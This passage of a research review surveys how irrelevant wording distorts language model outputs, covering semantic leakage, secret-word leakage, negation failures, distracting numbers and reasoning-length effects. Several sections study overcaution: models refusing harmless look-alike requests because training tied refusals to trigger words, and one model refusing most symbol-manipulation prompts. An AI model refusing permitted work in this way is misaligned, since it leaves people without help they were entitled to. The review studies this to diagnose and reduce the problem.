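which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A prompt scores 1 if the test completion is closer to "koalas" than the control completion is, 0 if it is further away, and 0.5 if there is a tie. The average score is the leak rate. If "koalas" had no influence, either completion would be equally likely to come out closer, and the leak rate would be 50 percent.

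Across 109 prompts and 13 models from OpenAI and Meta, leak rates ranged from 61 to 86 percent, depending on the model and the similarity measure. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose also compared the completions. Their judgements gave a leak rate of 66.7 percent for the largest Llama 3 model, below the automatic figures of 71 to 77 percent.

If the word causes a leak in a share *q* of the replies, and half of the rest count as leaks by chance, the leak rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)/2. A leak rate of 75 percent would then mean that the word affected half of the replies, not three quarters. The score also counts a barely noticeable shift the same as an obvious one.

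Most of the Llama models leaked more after they were fine-tuned to follow instructions. Gonen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning favours specific replies over bland ones, but they didn't test this.

*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the same prompts and on 720 new ones about colours. On the colour prompts, the smallest model leaked least, at about 61 percent. The model with 3 billion parameters leaked most, at 77 to 80 percent, but largely because it kept repeating the colour from the prompt.

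A model can have a low leak rate because it ignores the first sentence of the prompt, in which case it would also miss a relevant colour. The smallest model, for example, wrote about a "tree in the yard" whether the house in the prompt was black, green, brown or orange. The measure also counts some sensible replies as leakage. After "The house was painted green. She saw a", one model wrote "green house", which refers back to the house.

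*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) reports that emotional but irrelevant wording in a prompt changes the sentiment of the reply, and that targeted instructions can reduce the effect.

### Leakage or a fair guess

It is debatable whether "school bus driver" is wrong, because a reader could sensibly assume that the detail about yellow is there for a reason. The same is true of the irrelevant sentences added to medical exam questions.

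Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger link than we would expect in natural text. But they compared the completions only with those of control prompts, not with natural text or what people write. Their results therefore show that the word has an influence, but not that the influence is stronger than we would expect. They say leakage isn't necessarily good or bad, and Smilga argues that it can make writing richer and more varied.

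*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether leakage can be explained by models forming a coherent picture of one person. It used 246 prompts in three configurations. The first used pronouns ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is"), the second used the same name twice, and the third used two different people ("Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"). All nine models leaked more than chance in the third configuration, and four leaked more there than when both sentences were about the same person.

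Leakage therefore doesn't depend on a profile of one person. But the models may still treat neighbouring sentences as related, since a text that mentions Henry's koalas just before Michael's food could well imply a connection. Telling the models that the two sentences come from different texts would help test this.

The same study has stronger evidence on gender. Chen and colleagues collected 124 concepts stereotypically associated with one gender, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. Each prompt had a direct version, in which someone "shopped at a cosmetics store", and an indirect version, in which someone "walked past" one. The models had to give the person's likely gender.

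In the indirect version, female-associated concepts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 to 34.8 percent. Averaged over all the concepts, the indirect shift towards the stereotype was 73 percent as large as the direct one. For four base models, the researchers also measured how much each concept changed the log-odds of "she" against "he" as the next word. The log-odds shifted towards the stereotype by an average of 0.81 in the direct version and 0.66 in the indirect one, which multiplies the odds of the stereotypical pronoun by about 2.2 and 1.9.

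The direct version seems informative about gender when the question asks what is *likely*, although Chen and colleagues regard even this version as uninformative. If 80 percent of a shop's customers are women (an invented figure), "female" is a fair guess for a customer. But about half of the people who walk past the shop are women, so the indirect version gives almost no grounds for a guess. A careful guesser would shift a lot in the direct version and hardly at all in the indirect one, but the models shifted nearly as much in the indirect version as in the direct one.

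Some of the indirect prompts do contain a little information about gender, such as "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse", because people often have friends of their own gender. This could justify a small shift, but probably one much smaller than for the nurse. Neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the base models slightly towards "she", so the separate figures for female and male concepts are less reliable than their average.

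### Secret words

Leakage can't be a fair guess about what the user wants if the user has explicitly asked for a word to have no influence. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

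| Model | Correct guesses, "do not hint" (%) | Correct guesses, "actively avoid" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |

None of the stories contained the secret word, but when it was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". Similarly, the models in the physics experiment kept reasoning from energy without writing the word "energy".

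The last column shows the scores when the instructions told the models to avoid every theme or image connected with the secret word. Most fell far below 50 percent, because the models wrote about something so remote from the word that the reader picked the other story. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse", so anyone who knew about this habit could have worked out the word from the missing lighthouse.

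The percentages are less precise than they look. Each comes from about 420 comparisons, but these reuse the same 15 stories, so one unusually revealing story affects many comparisons. With 15 randomly chosen nouns, the top four models in the table scored lower under the "do not hint" instruction, at 60 to 70 percent, but still above chance.

Leakage also depends on the model having some choice in what it writes. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Giving the models a second word to focus on reduced leakage in some cases. With Llama 4, correct guesses of the real secret fell to 51 percent, while readers identified the second word 71 percent of the time. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which models told to avoid a concept rarely name it but still write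 text closer to it than they do without the instruction.

### How harmless wording becomes a trigger for refusal

Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest in 2023 to test models for false refusals. It includes 250 handwritten requests that resemble harmful ones but are harmless. Developers teach models to refuse by fine-tuning them on harmful requests paired with refusals. These requests also contain harmless wording, which the model can learn to associate with refusing.

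Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe how a refusal spreads from one request to another. If a model learns to refuse a harmful request *x*, its probability of refusing a different request *x*′ changes by an amount roughly proportional to the similarity of the two:

ΔP(refusal | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

*K*, the similarity between two requests, is large if the same changes to the model's internal numbers affect its replies to both. The researchers measured it on 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless ones that look harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful requests and their look-alikes stayed high throughout training, so learning to refuse the harmful requests made the model refuse the look-alikes more often too. In one small model, the probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10 percent during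 training.

However, the line between the groups isn't always clear. One of the paper's examples of a harmful request is about the process for "terminating people I don't like", which could be a manager's question about dismissing staff.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tried to isolate the harmless wording in harmful requests. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request from a training set, then rewrite the request with as few changes as possible so that nothing harmful remained. They kept only the rewritten requests that GPT-4o would answer, and called these refusal triggers. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely".

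They then fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B that had rarely refused anything. Its refusal rate on the triggers rose from 3.6 percent to 71.4 percent, even though ordinary requests with helpful answers had 80 percent of the weight in training. Each trigger is a minimally edited version of a harmful training request, so this works much like half of a paired test, and the model often refused despite the edit. The test is also close to a worst case, because few real questions match a training request so closely.

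When GPT-4o reworded the triggers but kept the same events and actions, the model still refused 70.6 percent of them. When GPT-4o could also drop events and actions, which removed the filing cabinet from the example, the rate fell to 45.4 percent. In these cases, the situation described therefore seems to trigger the refusal, rather than a particular word.

Xue and colleagues also recorded the internal state of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model at the last token of each question, from the 15th layer onward. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between questions and triggers. Harmless questions that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the ones it answered were.

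The researchers take this as evidence that closeness to a trigger leads to refusal. But the model's internal state at the end of a question, late in the network, may already reflect the coming refusal, so questions it is about to refuse would have similar states whatever the reason. Measuring the same distances in the model before safety training would be a better test.

A single word can also matter. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models on 256 harmful requests whose answers explained the problem without a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". In five further versions, they added the stock sentence only to answers whose requests contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. They then asked the models 50 harmless questions containing each word.

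After the training data linked the stock sentence to "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of the harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88 percent. The other four versions of the model still answered 88 to 90 percent of them. Answer rates also fell by 12 points for "steal", 10 for "drug" and 6 for "kill", each only in the version linked to that word. The rate for "money" fell by 24 points in its own version, but it also fell by 18 in every other version, so the link to "money" explains only about 6 points. With 50 questions per word, 6 points is three questions, so the evidence is much stronger for "shoot" than for "kill". This experiment is still the clearest evidence that a word can cause a false refusal, because it changed the link in the training data directly.

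### Remedies and their cost in safety

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues add the triggers to the training data with helpful answers. Kim and Kim leave out the stock refusal and train only on the reasons for refusing. Lu and colleagues add a stage before safety training in which the model learns to represent harmful requests differently from harmless requests that resemble them.

The table compares each remedy with the baseline safety training from the same study. All figures are percentages. The studies used different tests and judged replies differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

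| Remedy | Model | Harmless look-alikes answered, baseline | Harmless look-alikes answered, remedy | Harmful requests answered, baseline | Harmful requests answered, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers with helpful answers | Llama-3-8B | 0.2 | 40.8 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Reasons only | Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons only | Mistral-7B | 55 | 77 | 0 | 6 |
| Separation stage | Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 71 | 5 | 6 |
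| Separation stage | Llama-3-8B | 59 | 85 | 7 | 9 |

Every remedy in the table reduced false refusals but also let through more harmful requests. The first row looks impressive partly because its baseline model was so poor that it refused 96 percent of school mathematics problems. Xue and colleagues also write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but their results never show this in the experiments with ordinary fine-tuning.

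Lu and colleagues' method reduces safety the least, but it has other drawbacks. Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45 to 39 percent, and a language model judge rated its replies better than the baseline's in only 46 percent of comparisons. The researchers used XSTest requests in the separation stage, so the table gives results from a different test, OR-Bench.

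Kim and Kim's results also suggest why the stock sentence does harm. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 percent of the harmless XSTest questions when each refusal began with the sentence, and 71 percent when it was left out. Replacing the sentence with "Thank you for asking!" raised the figure only to 44 percent, while fifteen differently worded refusals gave 55 percent. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from always opening the same way, whatever the words mean. This fits the earlier experiments, in which "Okay" and even "Chicken" became linked to a way of answering. With explanations that named the specific request and its danger, the model answered the most harmless questions, 80 percent, but it also complied with 4 to 5 percent of harmful requests.

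Whether these trade-offs are worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage an answer would do. If 10 out of 1,000 requests containing risky words are harmful, then at the rates in the table for Llama-3.1-8B, training on reasons only would give about 188 more people a useful answer and produce 0.4 more harmful answers. That is worthwhile if the harmful requests are for insults, but perhaps not if they are for help with a weapon. The tests count both kinds of request equally.

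## How association and reasoning compete inside the network

When a model answers as if the word "not" were missing from a question, it may have failed to process the word, or it may have processed it correctly but still given the usual answer because other parts of the network had a stronger effect on the output. Both cases produce the same reply, so researchers need access to the model's weights to tell them apart. They therefore work mostly with open models, whose developers publish the weights.

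### How a correct computation can lose

A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has about 30 layers, each with a set of attention heads and an MLP layer. For every position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state at that position. Each component reads the list and adds its own output to it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write the final state at the last position as

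*h* = *E* + Σ (*A*<sub>i</sub> + *M*<sub>i</sub>)

where *E* stands for the numbers the position starts with, and *A*<sub>i</sub> and *M*<sub>i</sub> for what the attention heads and the MLP layer add in layer *i*. The model then converts *h* into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, this conversion is linear, so a word's score is the sum of what all the components contribute to it. The difference between two words' scores is the log-odds between them.

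Suppose a model has to continue "An animal that cannot fly is a", and the only candidates are "bird" and "dog". The contributions in this example are invented.

| Component | Score for "bird" | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle attention layers, which respond to "cannot fly" | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Late attention layers, which respond to "fly" | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.5 |

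The middle layers work correctly, but "bird" still leads "dog" by 0.5 logits, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. Without the late layers, "dog" would lead by 2.5 logits, or about 12 to 1.

If the prompt says "can fly" instead, the middle layers might add 1.0 to "bird" and nothing to "dog". "Bird" then leads by 4.0, which makes it about 55 times as likely as "dog". The negation cuts that ratio to 1.6. A test that records only the top answer would miss this change, because the answer is "bird" both times.

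Researchers can test whether a real network works like this by switching off a component, which is called ablation. If an error then disappears, the component contributed to it. But later components use the output of earlier ones, so switching one off also changes others, and the effect is rarely as simple as deleting a row from the table. If nothing changes, another component may have compensated.

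Probing means training a simple classifier to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Patching, in which researchers copy a state from one run of the model into another, can show that the state influences the answer.

### Birds that cannot fly

In a study by Zhou and colleagues, a language model produced the sentence "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, with an affirmative and a negated version of each prompt. For example, the right answer might be "frog" when the prompt asks for an animal that is an amphibian, and "dog" when it asks for one that is not. A model passed if it gave the right word a higher score than the wrong one.

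They tested six base models with about 7 billion parameters. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Affirmative prompts right | Negated prompts right | Negation shifts the odds the right way | Negated prompts right, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
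| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

On the negated prompts, the models did about as well as chance. But adding the negation nearly always moved the odds towards the right word. If the models had ignored the negation, the odds would have moved the right way only about half the time.

To find what kept the usual answer ranked first, Zhou and colleagues switched off attention from a chosen layer onward. They let the last position attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no information about the question. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent. Accuracy on the affirmative prompts stayed close to normal, so the late attention layers helped little on these questions.

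The reported gain is larger than it would be on new questions, because the researchers picked the best starting layer for each model using the same questions they tested it on. About a third of the negated answers were still wrong, so late attention can't be the only cause. Although the researchers refer to "shortcut attention heads", they switched off whole layers of attention, so the study doesn't identify the individual heads responsible.

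A narrower ablation in Llama-3.1 gives better evidence of competition. Switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while switching it off around layer 17 improved accuracy. Attention in these two neighbouring parts of the network therefore has opposite effects on the answer.

The researchers also traced how the model handles negation. By layer 4, a probe at the end of the negated phrase could detect almost perfectly whether the phrase contained a "not", so early attention heads had moved that information there. When the researchers converted the output of the middle attention layers directly into words, "not a gas" gave "solid" and "not located near the ocean" gave "inland". The model seems to build a representation of the opposite, and it also lowers the scores of words related to the negated idea, though less often.

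A language model judge found at least one word that fitted the negated phrase in over 80 percent of the questions. This test was lenient, because a match could come from any of the top ten words in each of nine layers. Stronger evidence is that such words were most common at layer 14, where ablation also did the most damage.

To investigate where the bias comes from, Zhou and colleagues studied OLMo-2, whose developers have released copies saved at various points in pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, even though the model responded to negation from an early stage. We would expect this if a model learns which words go together before it learns how much weight to give "not". But the evidence is one accuracy curve from one model, and the researchers didn't repeat the ablation on the earlier copies, so the link between the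 early fall and the late attention layers is a guess.

### Heads that name the task

In the bird example, the model had to combine two words. Often it only has to identify the task, and whether it succeeds depends on how the prompt is phrased. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same set of words, using some prompts that described the task and others that gave examples. Accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts.

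Yang and colleagues converted the output of individual attention heads into words and found that some heads produced words describing the task. For "The capital city of Japan is", one head produced "cities". For a question about which company makes the Mini E, the same head produced "companies". When the task was to give opposites, other heads produced "opposite" and "reverse". The researchers call these lexical task heads. Other heads, called retrieval heads, produce the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

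Across 17 simple tasks, descriptions and examples shared an average of 73 percent of their lexical task heads. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of these heads, and less strongly. To test whether this mattered, the researchers replaced the heads' output in failing prompts with an amplified average from successful ones. Some of the failing prompts then led to the right answer, and more of the retrieval heads produced it.

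This may explain why a small change in wording can matter so much. If the task signal is weak, words that usually appear with the subject can decide the answer. One question asks who produced the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*. The model sometimes names the film instead of the right answer, Dodge.

A misleading example in the prompt can also strengthen a rival task. Yang and colleagues gave the model the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", followed by "Bluesmobile". North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin. The model answered "America". In such prompts, the heads for "producer" were weaker and those for "country" were stronger than in prompts with clearer examples.

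"America" is a defensible answer here because the example fits both tasks. The experiment still shows how a cue might work. The word "normal" in the question about pins on a curved sheet could strengthen the heads for statistics and weaken those for geometry, although the study did not test technical terms.

The definition of a lexical task head is loose. A head qualifies if, in at least 10 percent of the prompts, one of its top ten words is on the researchers' list for the task. These heads account for 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task, so in some tasks most of the performance comes from other parts of the network.

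### Causal questions without their names

Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, examined questions in which the names shouldn't matter at all. In one, the probability that a husband sets the alarm is 77 percent. The alarm rings with a probability of 76 percent if he sets it and 26 percent if he doesn't. Is a ringing alarm less likely than a silent one? The probability of ringing is

0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 ≈ 0.65

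so the answer is no. It remains no if *X*<sub>2</sub> replaces "husband" and *X*<sub>3</sub> replaces "alarm".

Models often answer the two versions differently. Yu considers two explanations. The version with placeholders may lack information the model needs, or the model's internal state may still contain the information, but the model doesn't use it in the same way. To decide between them, he fine-tuned models on both versions of 1,500 questions from CLadder, a collection of causal questions like the one about the alarm. The training penalised wrong answers to either version and disagreement between the two answers. He then examined what had changed inside the models.

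These are the percentages of right answers for Qwen2.5-7B, which trained only on CLadder questions.

| Test | Names, before | Placeholders, before | Names, after | Placeholders, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 62.5 | 54.5 | 86.8 | 89.3 |
| CRASS | 84.5 | 50.5 | 87.0 | 62.2 |
| e-CARE | 81.5 | 58.5 | 81.0 | 62.2 |

Training on both versions produced most of the benefit, since it reduced the CLadder gap from 8 points to 1 even without the penalty for disagreement. Training on the named version alone widened the gap to 9.5 points.

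The original CLadder gap is small, and Yu reports that on larger samples it is hard to distinguish from chance. He therefore relies on the other two tests, CRASS and e-CARE, where the gaps are much larger. But their questions are about everyday causes and effects, and the answers can depend on what the words mean. For example, nobody can say what happens when *X*<sub>1</sub> falls on *X*<sub>2</sub> without knowing that *X*<sub>1</sub> is a glass and *X*<sub>2</sub> is a stone floor. If some questions have this problem, part of the gap comes from missing information rather than a flaw in the model.

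Yu's main evidence against missing information is a probe he trained to identify the variable names from the model's internal state on the named version, then applied to the placeholder version. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe identified the right group of names 48 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 69.5 percent after, so fine-tuning hadn't closed the gap by removing information about the story from the model's internal state. But the placeholder version of the alarm question still contains the words "ringing" and "silent", which reveal that it is about an alarm, and a model doesn't need the names to do the arithmetic.

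Patching gives more direct evidence. Yu took the internal state at the last position of the named version, about 80 percent of the way through the network, and copied it into the run with placeholders. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the same answer as on the named version 97 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent when the state came from a random other question. The copied state carries the answer, but at that depth the answer may already be largely determined, so the experiment shows where the two versions differ more than why.

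Yu also tried to convert one kind of state into the other with a single fixed correction, estimated from 500 questions, but it didn't close the gap on any of the causal tests. The difference seems to depend on the individual question, rather than being a general "placeholder effect" that someone could subtract from every question.

### Irrelevant numbers

An irrelevant detail can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second. The prompt also gave the area of the laboratory floor. The model correctly answered 36 joules whether the area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to that answer was almost two thirds lower at 80 square metres than at 10.

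The researchers built 155 sets of four such prompts and used algebra software to confirm that the changed detail can't affect the answer. Their measure is the largest drop from the first version to any of the other three:

*S* = max<sub>j</sub> [log *p*<sub>first</sub> − log *p*<sub>j</sub>]

where *p* is the probability of the right answer and the logarithm is the natural one. They called a set sensitive if *S* was at least 0.5, which means that the probability fell by at least 39 percent. Half of the 140 sets in the main comparison were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B and 23 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Only 25 sets were sensitive for both models.

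Some of the largest drops in the probability of the right answer occurred when the irrelevant number was close to that answer. In one problem, the right answer is a torque of 6.928 newton metres, and the prompt also mentions the torque of an unrelated machine. The right answer was about 23,000 times less probable when the machine's torque was 6.9 than when it was 3.5.

The huge drop in probability is less dramatic than it sounds because the probability was already below one in a billion billion. Qwen got all four versions wrong, and its answer in the version with the huge drop was 6.84, the closest of the four to the correct value. Across the 100 sets with an irrelevant number in the same unit as the answer, the size of the drop barely correlated with how close the two numbers were.

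The measure also takes the largest of three differences, so small random shifts will tend to raise it. Comparing these drops with those from a harmless rewording would show how much of each drop is due to the irrelevant number.

Mishra and colleagues then tested whether the model's internal state can be used to predict, before the model answers, that a problem is sensitive. A probe in layer 18 of Qwen had an AUROC of 0.760, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen sensitive problem above a randomly chosen stable one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much simpler method, based only on the model's uncertainty about its next token, scored 0.727. With 135 sets, that difference could easily be due to chance. Internal states therefore predict sensitivity to some extent, but the study doesn't establish that probing them works better than measuring the model's uncertainty.

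On 20 strongly sensitive sets, the distracting number lowered the model's confidence in the right answer. After four attention heads in layer 16 were switched off, the number raised that confidence instead. One head accounted for nearly all of this change. Random disturbances of the same size had almost no effect, and accuracy on 40 other sets barely changed. This is good evidence that the head matters, but an ideal repair would have removed the number's effect rather than reversing it.

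### Differences between tasks and models

Mishra and colleagues found no reliable effect from the same ablation in Llama-3.1-8B or in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at least in the places they tried. Even in Qwen, it worked on irrelevant quantities but mostly failed when the prompts stated one relevant quantity in different units.

Other components also vary with the task, so there may be no single "association circuit" that researchers could find once and switch off everywhere. Yang and colleagues found that unrelated tasks often use different lexical task heads. Yu's fixed correction failed on causal questions, but a more flexible version partly worked on puzzles about the order and colour of objects. Attention doesn't explain everything either, since fine-tuning only the MLP layers was roughly enough to teach small models to use theorems better.

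Most of the detailed results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters giving answers of a single word or number. Models that reason in writing produce hundreds of tokens before the answer, and the components compete again at each token. None of these experiments followed the competition through a long solution or examined the car wash question or the "right angle" problems.

### Errors that look like correct recall

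*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that errors caused by word associations are the hardest to detect. For example, a model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city often occur together. It retrieves "Chicago" in much the same way as when it correctly answers a question about where he began his political career. A program that looks for a distinctive trace of the error in the network may therefore fail to warn users before they rely on the answer.

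The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the answers into three groups. The model answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name, such as "Barack Obama", and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because it depended on what the model had learned about the subject. There were 1,406 associated errors. The other 7,381 were unassociated and seemed closer to guesses, like naming a random city for an unknown person.

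They then tested several ways of telling wrong answers from right ones. The table gives AUROC scores, which are again 0.5 for guessing.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Internal state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
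| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The model's confidence did not help identify errors caused by association, because it was about as high for those errors as for correct answers. Detecting them from the model's internal states worked somewhat better than guessing, but not reliably.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the researchers sorted them. They selected these errors for their strong dependence on the subject's name, which correct answers usually share, and they acknowledge this effect in the attention results. The other internal measurements provide only part of the independent support the researchers claim, because an answer that depends heavily on the name will probably resemble a correct one in those measurements too. The poor detection scores are still a practical problem, whatever the reason for the resemblance.

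Teaching the model to refuse had similar results. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new prompts that led to such errors but only 28 percent of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5 percent of prompts it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for prompts that led to them to 33 percent.

Associated errors are also more common on well-known subjects. They made up 1 percent of answers about the least popular third of subjects and 14 percent of answers about the most popular third. In the most popular third, they accounted for almost 30 percent of all errors. A warning system tuned on obscure facts could therefore look reliable but miss many of the mistakes people encounter.

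Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources. Their detectors examined the subject, the attention to it and the final state, but not whether the model had processed the relation in the question. In the Obama example, the relation "born in" makes Chicago wrong. If the lexical task heads for birthplace are only weakly active when a model makes this mistake, they might reveal errors that its confidence doesn't. Measuring those heads on the same 1,406 errors would test this directly.

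## Whether scale, longer reasoning and other remedies help

Larger models have nearly stopped making these errors on the scientific traps, but the results from medicine, everyday advice and free writing are less encouraging. The table compares a weaker or smaller model with a stronger or larger one on each test. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Test | What counts as an error | Weaker or smaller model | Stronger or larger model |
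|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific traps | Any wrong answer, if the model solved the parent problem | 29 (Qwen-3.5-9B) | 3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MedEinst | Repeating the old diagnosis, if the control was right | 37 (Lingshu-7B) | 52 (GPT-5) |
| CORE-100 | Missing a condition that holds | 20 (Llama 4 Scout) | 8 (GPT-5.4) |
| CORE-100 | Acting on a condition that doesn't hold | 39 (Llama 4 Scout) | 31 (GPT-5.4) |
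| Colour prompts | A reply closer in meaning to the irrelevant colour | 61 (Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion) | 77 to 80 (Qwen2.5, 3 billion) |

The studies disagree partly because they count different errors. The science study counts every wrong answer on a trap, while MedEinst's trap rate leaves out wrong answers that name a third disease. If those are included, the small model Lingshu-7B fails 79 percent of the traps whose control it got right, GPT-5 fails 71 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro fails 80 percent. GPT-5 then does slightly better than Lingshu-7B instead of worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still does no better.

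The choice of questions also affects scores. A leading model had to be able to solve each scientific trap, which favoured strong models, while researchers looked for unpuzzles and SaliTrap questions that fooled a model. MedEinst's near ties make it hard for any model to score highly.

On CORE-100, the strongest models almost never miss conditions that are present but still act on absent ones, so a test that counted only misses would make the problem look solved. Stronger models aren't always more selective, since GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than Qwen3-32B. On the colour prompts, part of the rise with size occurs because larger models start to use the whole prompt.

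Models described as "stronger" may differ in training data, fine-tuning and reasoning as well as size. Within the Qwen3 family, the MedEinst trap rate stopped falling at 32 billion parameters.

*CogBattery* (2026) compared a wider range of models with people on a text version of the Stroop task. In the original task, people see the name of a colour printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink's colour. When word and colour matched, the models were right 92.6 percent of the time and the people 97.6 percent. When they conflicted, the models' accuracy fell to 55.5 percent and the people's to 92.5 percent. Overall, conflict lowered accuracy far more for the models than for people, but among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters the difference shrank to about 9 points, and only four of the nine showed it.

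Nine models is a small sample, but this is fairly good evidence that size helps a model follow a plain instruction that conflicts with a strong habit. It doesn't show that size also helps with unstated conditions, such as the one in the car wash question.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, and 5 of the rolls turn out a little small. There are 48 rolls, but a model that has learned to use every number in a school problem may subtract 5 and answer 43. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier on problems with such irrelevant details, a test known as GSM-NoOp. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), they reported accuracy drops of up to 65 percent and concluded that the models were matching patterns.

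*DAGGER* (2026) ran a similar test in a language with relatively little training text. When the prompt contained five worked examples with written steps, distracting information lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's score from 53.7 to 13.0 percent. On another set of problems, LLaMA 3 8B lost only 3.2 points, but it had solved just 26.4 percent without the distracting information, so it had less to lose. Models made the most errors when the extra number belonged to something closely related to the subject of the question. In a problem about one bakery, for example, it might be the number of rolls in the bakery next door.

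Reasoning models did better than ordinary models in the same study, and Qwen3-8B had the highest score, 71.4 percent. But distractors still lowered the reasoning models' scores by 14.2 to 19.9 points, and these models wrote about five times as many tokens as ordinary ones.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested some of the strongest models of early 2026 on mathematics problems with transformed text. On average, accuracy fell by only 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while open models lost much more. Some transformations still caused trouble. Gemini, for example, scored 99 percent on a set of competition problems when the text snaked horizontally and 65 percent when the same text ran vertically.

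Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, but it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so much of its loss probably doesn't reflect bad mathematics. The transformations also make a problem harder to read without adding anything misleading, so a model that can read text in a snaking line might still subtract the five small rolls.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to detect the cue's influence, but also more chances to be distracted by an irrelevant detail. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) studied this with very easy questions whose answer was always 2. A prompt might begin with the statement that you have an apple and an orange, continue with one to five distracting statements about probabilities, or pieces of Python code, and end with a question about how many fruits you have.

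The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two experiments. In the controlled one, they told the model how much to reason. In the natural one, they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

On the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85 to 90 percent of the time when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent in the natural experiment with five distractors. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

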